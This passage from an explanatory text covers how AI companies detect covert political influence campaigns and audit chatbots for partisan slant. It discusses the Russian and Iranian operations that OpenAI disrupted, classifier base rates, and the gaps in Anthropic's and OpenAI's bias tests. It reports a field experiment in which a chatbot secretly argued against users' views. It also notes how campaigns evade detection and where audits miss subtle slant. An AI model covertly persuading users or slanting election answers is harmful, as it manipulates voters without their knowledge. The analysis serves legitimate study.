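Someone who posts a single contracts message can deny that it accuses Vale of anything. If the same person posts forty versions under forty invented names, that denial is no defence against a rule on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of the people behind them. The definition covers both true and false statements, whether they hint at an accusation or make it plainly.

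### What an account can show

An AI company can look for at least four patterns. Each has innocent explanations.

| Pattern | What the account might contain | Who might do this innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Requests for 400 versions of one post | A researcher building a test for classifiers |
| Targeting | One version for renters and another for pensioners, with a list of recipients | A council officer adapting a public notice |
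| False identities | Posts in the voices of a dozen invented residents | A novelist |
| Coordinated posting | Code that logs in to many accounts, or a posting schedule | A firm that runs several accounts under its own name |

Few innocent users would match several rows. A novelist may need the invented residents but has no use for the login code.

Looking at whole accounts also helps when violations are rare. The classifier in the earlier example had 94% recall and a 4% false positive rate, but only about 2% of its flags were correct when one message in 1,000 was a violation. Suppose a company uses it on 100,000 accounts with ten political messages each, and every message in 100 of those accounts is a violation. If the company investigates an account only after five flags, it would catch practically all 100 violators. About one innocent account in 46,000 would collect five flags by chance,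 so the company would investigate about two innocent people, and 98% of its investigations would be justified.

This assumes that the classifier makes its mistakes at random, which is unrealistic. A reporter who covers city contracts writes about officials and their relatives every week, and a classifier that misreads one of those messages will probably misread the next. If one innocent account in 200 belonged to someone like that, the company would investigate about 500 innocent people along with the 100 violators. More flags from the same classifier wouldn't help investigators tell the two groups apart. They need a different kind of evidence, such as false names, which the reporter has no reason to use.

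Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* describes accounts whose words alone would have revealed very little. They produced comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills, a complaint any American household might make. But the operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and posed as Americans on X. A second group of accounts made cartoons against tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump but never the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Xi's absence from a single cartoon would not seem odd, but the instruction to leave him out is strong evidence of the series' purpose. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts with invented US-based personas that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins.

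### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

The best recent example is a pair of campaigns that OpenAI made public on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

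Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), OpenAI believes that these employees worked in good faith and did not know that Russians employed them. A classifier applied to one of their articles might have detected no deception, because the deception was about who controlled the centre.

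Other parts of the campaign were plainly false, including fake leaked documents and a fake audio clip about the water supply in La Paz, but one part worked by implication. The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. People could conclude from the school event that Ukrainians were Nazi sympathisers without the operatives saying so.

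The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, mostly about the war between the US and Iran. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Freelance writers use chatbots for the same tasks every day, but they don't normally use several false identities.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about who was behind the accounts. The operators wrote mainly in Russian or Persian and connected through VPNs. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so it could have closed the Russian accounts without judging their content. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. These reports were the most revealing evidence, because they discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center. OpenAI concluded that the group probably ran the centre rather than just working for it.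 The operators also asked about Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary force Wagner, far more often than about any other Russian organisation.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". But NPR, Johnson and Antoniuk don't explain how OpenAI first noticed the accounts. The internal reports may have led investigators to the accounts, or investigators may have found the reports after opening the accounts for another reason. If the reports were essential to detection, a more careful group that wrote its reports elsewhere might have escaped. The reports also weren't entirely reliable, since the Russians sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

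Detection was also slow. The first Iranian article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, about 15 months later. A local election would be over long before an investigation of that length finished. OpenAI rated the impact of the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, where few earlier campaigns had scored above 2.

### Users who leave no pattern

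When a volunteer writes one post about Vale's brother under their own name, investigators have no other posts or accounts to compare it with. Even a few posts over several weeks look much the same whether the author is smearing Vale or honestly worried about the tenders. So account review can catch organised deception, but it doesn't help with insinuation by one person acting alone.

A campaign can also avoid detection by the model's developer if it runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer then has no record of the requests, and writing 400 versions of a two-sentence hint doesn't take a leading model. The only pattern left would be on the social network where the posts appeared. Other operators divide their work among several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform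 and may involve several AI models. The Russian-origin operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) used other companies' tools to generate videos, and it was still active a year after OpenAI first wrote about it.

Monitoring accounts reduces users' privacy to some extent. OpenAI knew about wages and dismissals at the Social Research Center because its investigators could read about them. A union or an opposition party that drafts internal memos with a chatbot leaves the same kind of record, and OpenAI's campaign rules permit staff memos and planning documents. According to its election page, OpenAI monitors accounts "with privacy safeguards in place", but the page doesn't describe them. In the example with the reporters, five out of six people under investigation would be innocent. That might be acceptable if investigators looked only at automated summaries, but much less so if they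 read every conversation.

### Slant across many answers

Patterns matter even more when the model itself is the speaker. If a voter asks about Councillor Vale and the chatbot leaves out a scandal, that one omission may not reflect bias, because the answer had to be short and the next one might mention the scandal.

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions about Vale and the same 100 about a rival with a comparable scandal. The model mentions the scandal in 70 answers about Vale and 40 about the rival. The standard error of the gap, or how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 7 percentage points. The 30-point gap is more than four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With ten answers each, seven mentions against four would give the same gap but a standard error of about 21 points, so the auditor could conclude very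 little. Smaller slants take far more answers to detect. For a 5-point gap to reach twice its standard error, the auditor would need about 800 answers per candidate.

The gap may exist because newspapers covered Vale's scandal more, or because the two scandals are less comparable than the auditor thought. To rule out these explanations, the auditor could give the model the same invented biography many times, changing only the name and party. Any large gap would then have to come from the name or the party. But this test wouldn't measure the model's answers to voters about the real Vale, which depend on its training data and online search results.

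### What the companies' bias tests measure

Anthropic uses a version of this approach. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make similar requests from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Another model then grades the answers on three things:

- whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence
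- whether they acknowledge opposing views
- whether the model refuses either request.

In April 2026, Anthropic published scores on the first measure of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the public documentation for the test, the grader gives a probability that each pair is even-handed, and anything above 0.5 counts as a pass. A score of 95% means about 19 pairs in 20 passed. It doesn't show how slanted the rest were, or in which direction. A model whose failures all favoured one party would get the same score as one whose failures were evenly split.

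The one-point difference between the two models could easily be chance, even if the April test used all 1,350 pairs. Scores also depend on the grader. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, and people agreed on 85% in a similar exercise, so graders disagreed on more pairs than the roughly 5% that the best models failed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation. The test can still detect large differences, such as the one in 2025 between Llama 4 (66%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%).

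OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer separately. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), based on whether the answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's slant, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason. OpenAI recognises that bias can lie in what an answer leaves out or implies "even when individual facts are correct".

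GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. When bias appeared, one-sided coverage was among the three most common forms. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that total includes answers on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and computer code, so the share among political answers must be higher.

| Kind of slant | Anthropic's paired prompts | OpenAI's evaluation | Counting mentions of a scandal |
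|---|---|---|---|
| A strong case for one side and a weak one for the other | Yes | Only if it shows within a single answer | No |
| Leaving out a legitimate viewpoint | Yes, if it makes the two answers unequal | Yes | No |
| A sly closing remark about one side | Only if the grader notices | Only if the grader notices | No |
| Mentioning one candidate's scandal more often | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |

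The last row is the problem in the Vale case. Anthropic's pairs set opposing political positions against each other, but a voter who asks about Vale hasn't taken a position. OpenAI's grader would have to know about the scandal to notice that an answer left it out. Even if it did, each answer might be a reasonable selection of facts and score close to zero, while the answers repeatedly favoured the same candidate.

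Both tests have other gaps. Anthropic's test covers only single replies, mostly about American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that subtle differences in word choice are hard to capture. OpenAI's test leaves out answers that rely on web search. That is a large omission for elections, because Anthropic's models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. The model's choice of sources could slant those answers.

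### A chatbot that argued covertly

A measurable slant may have little effect on voters. The best evidence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they switched some participants to a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. The others used the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

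| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert shift of one point could be chance. The result on the broader attitude scale was just significant by a one-sided test.

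The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the covert version never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions. A passing mention in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, though that comparison is less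 reliable.

The experiment tested covert argument, not implicature. The chatbot argued for or against basic income in plain words and hid only its instructions to persuade. A chatbot that insinuated something about Vale would hide part of the message itself. It could do this through its choice of facts, without raising a new subject, so it might have more opportunities to persuade, but each hint might have less effect than an argument. The experiment doesn't show which difference would matter more, and it concerned an economic policy rather than a candidate.

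Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could find it by repeatedly entering the same prompts and looking for changes. Auditors wouldn't need a rival with a comparable scandal, because they would compare the model with its own earlier answers, but they would miss a slant that had been there from the start.

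Auditors also have to ask about the right contests. According to Anthropic's review of the midterms, elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of US conversations in the company's September sample and more than 5% on Election Day. The review also found that users wanted help choosing far more often in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges. A council election is probably similar, and an audit built around national topics would not include a question about Vale.
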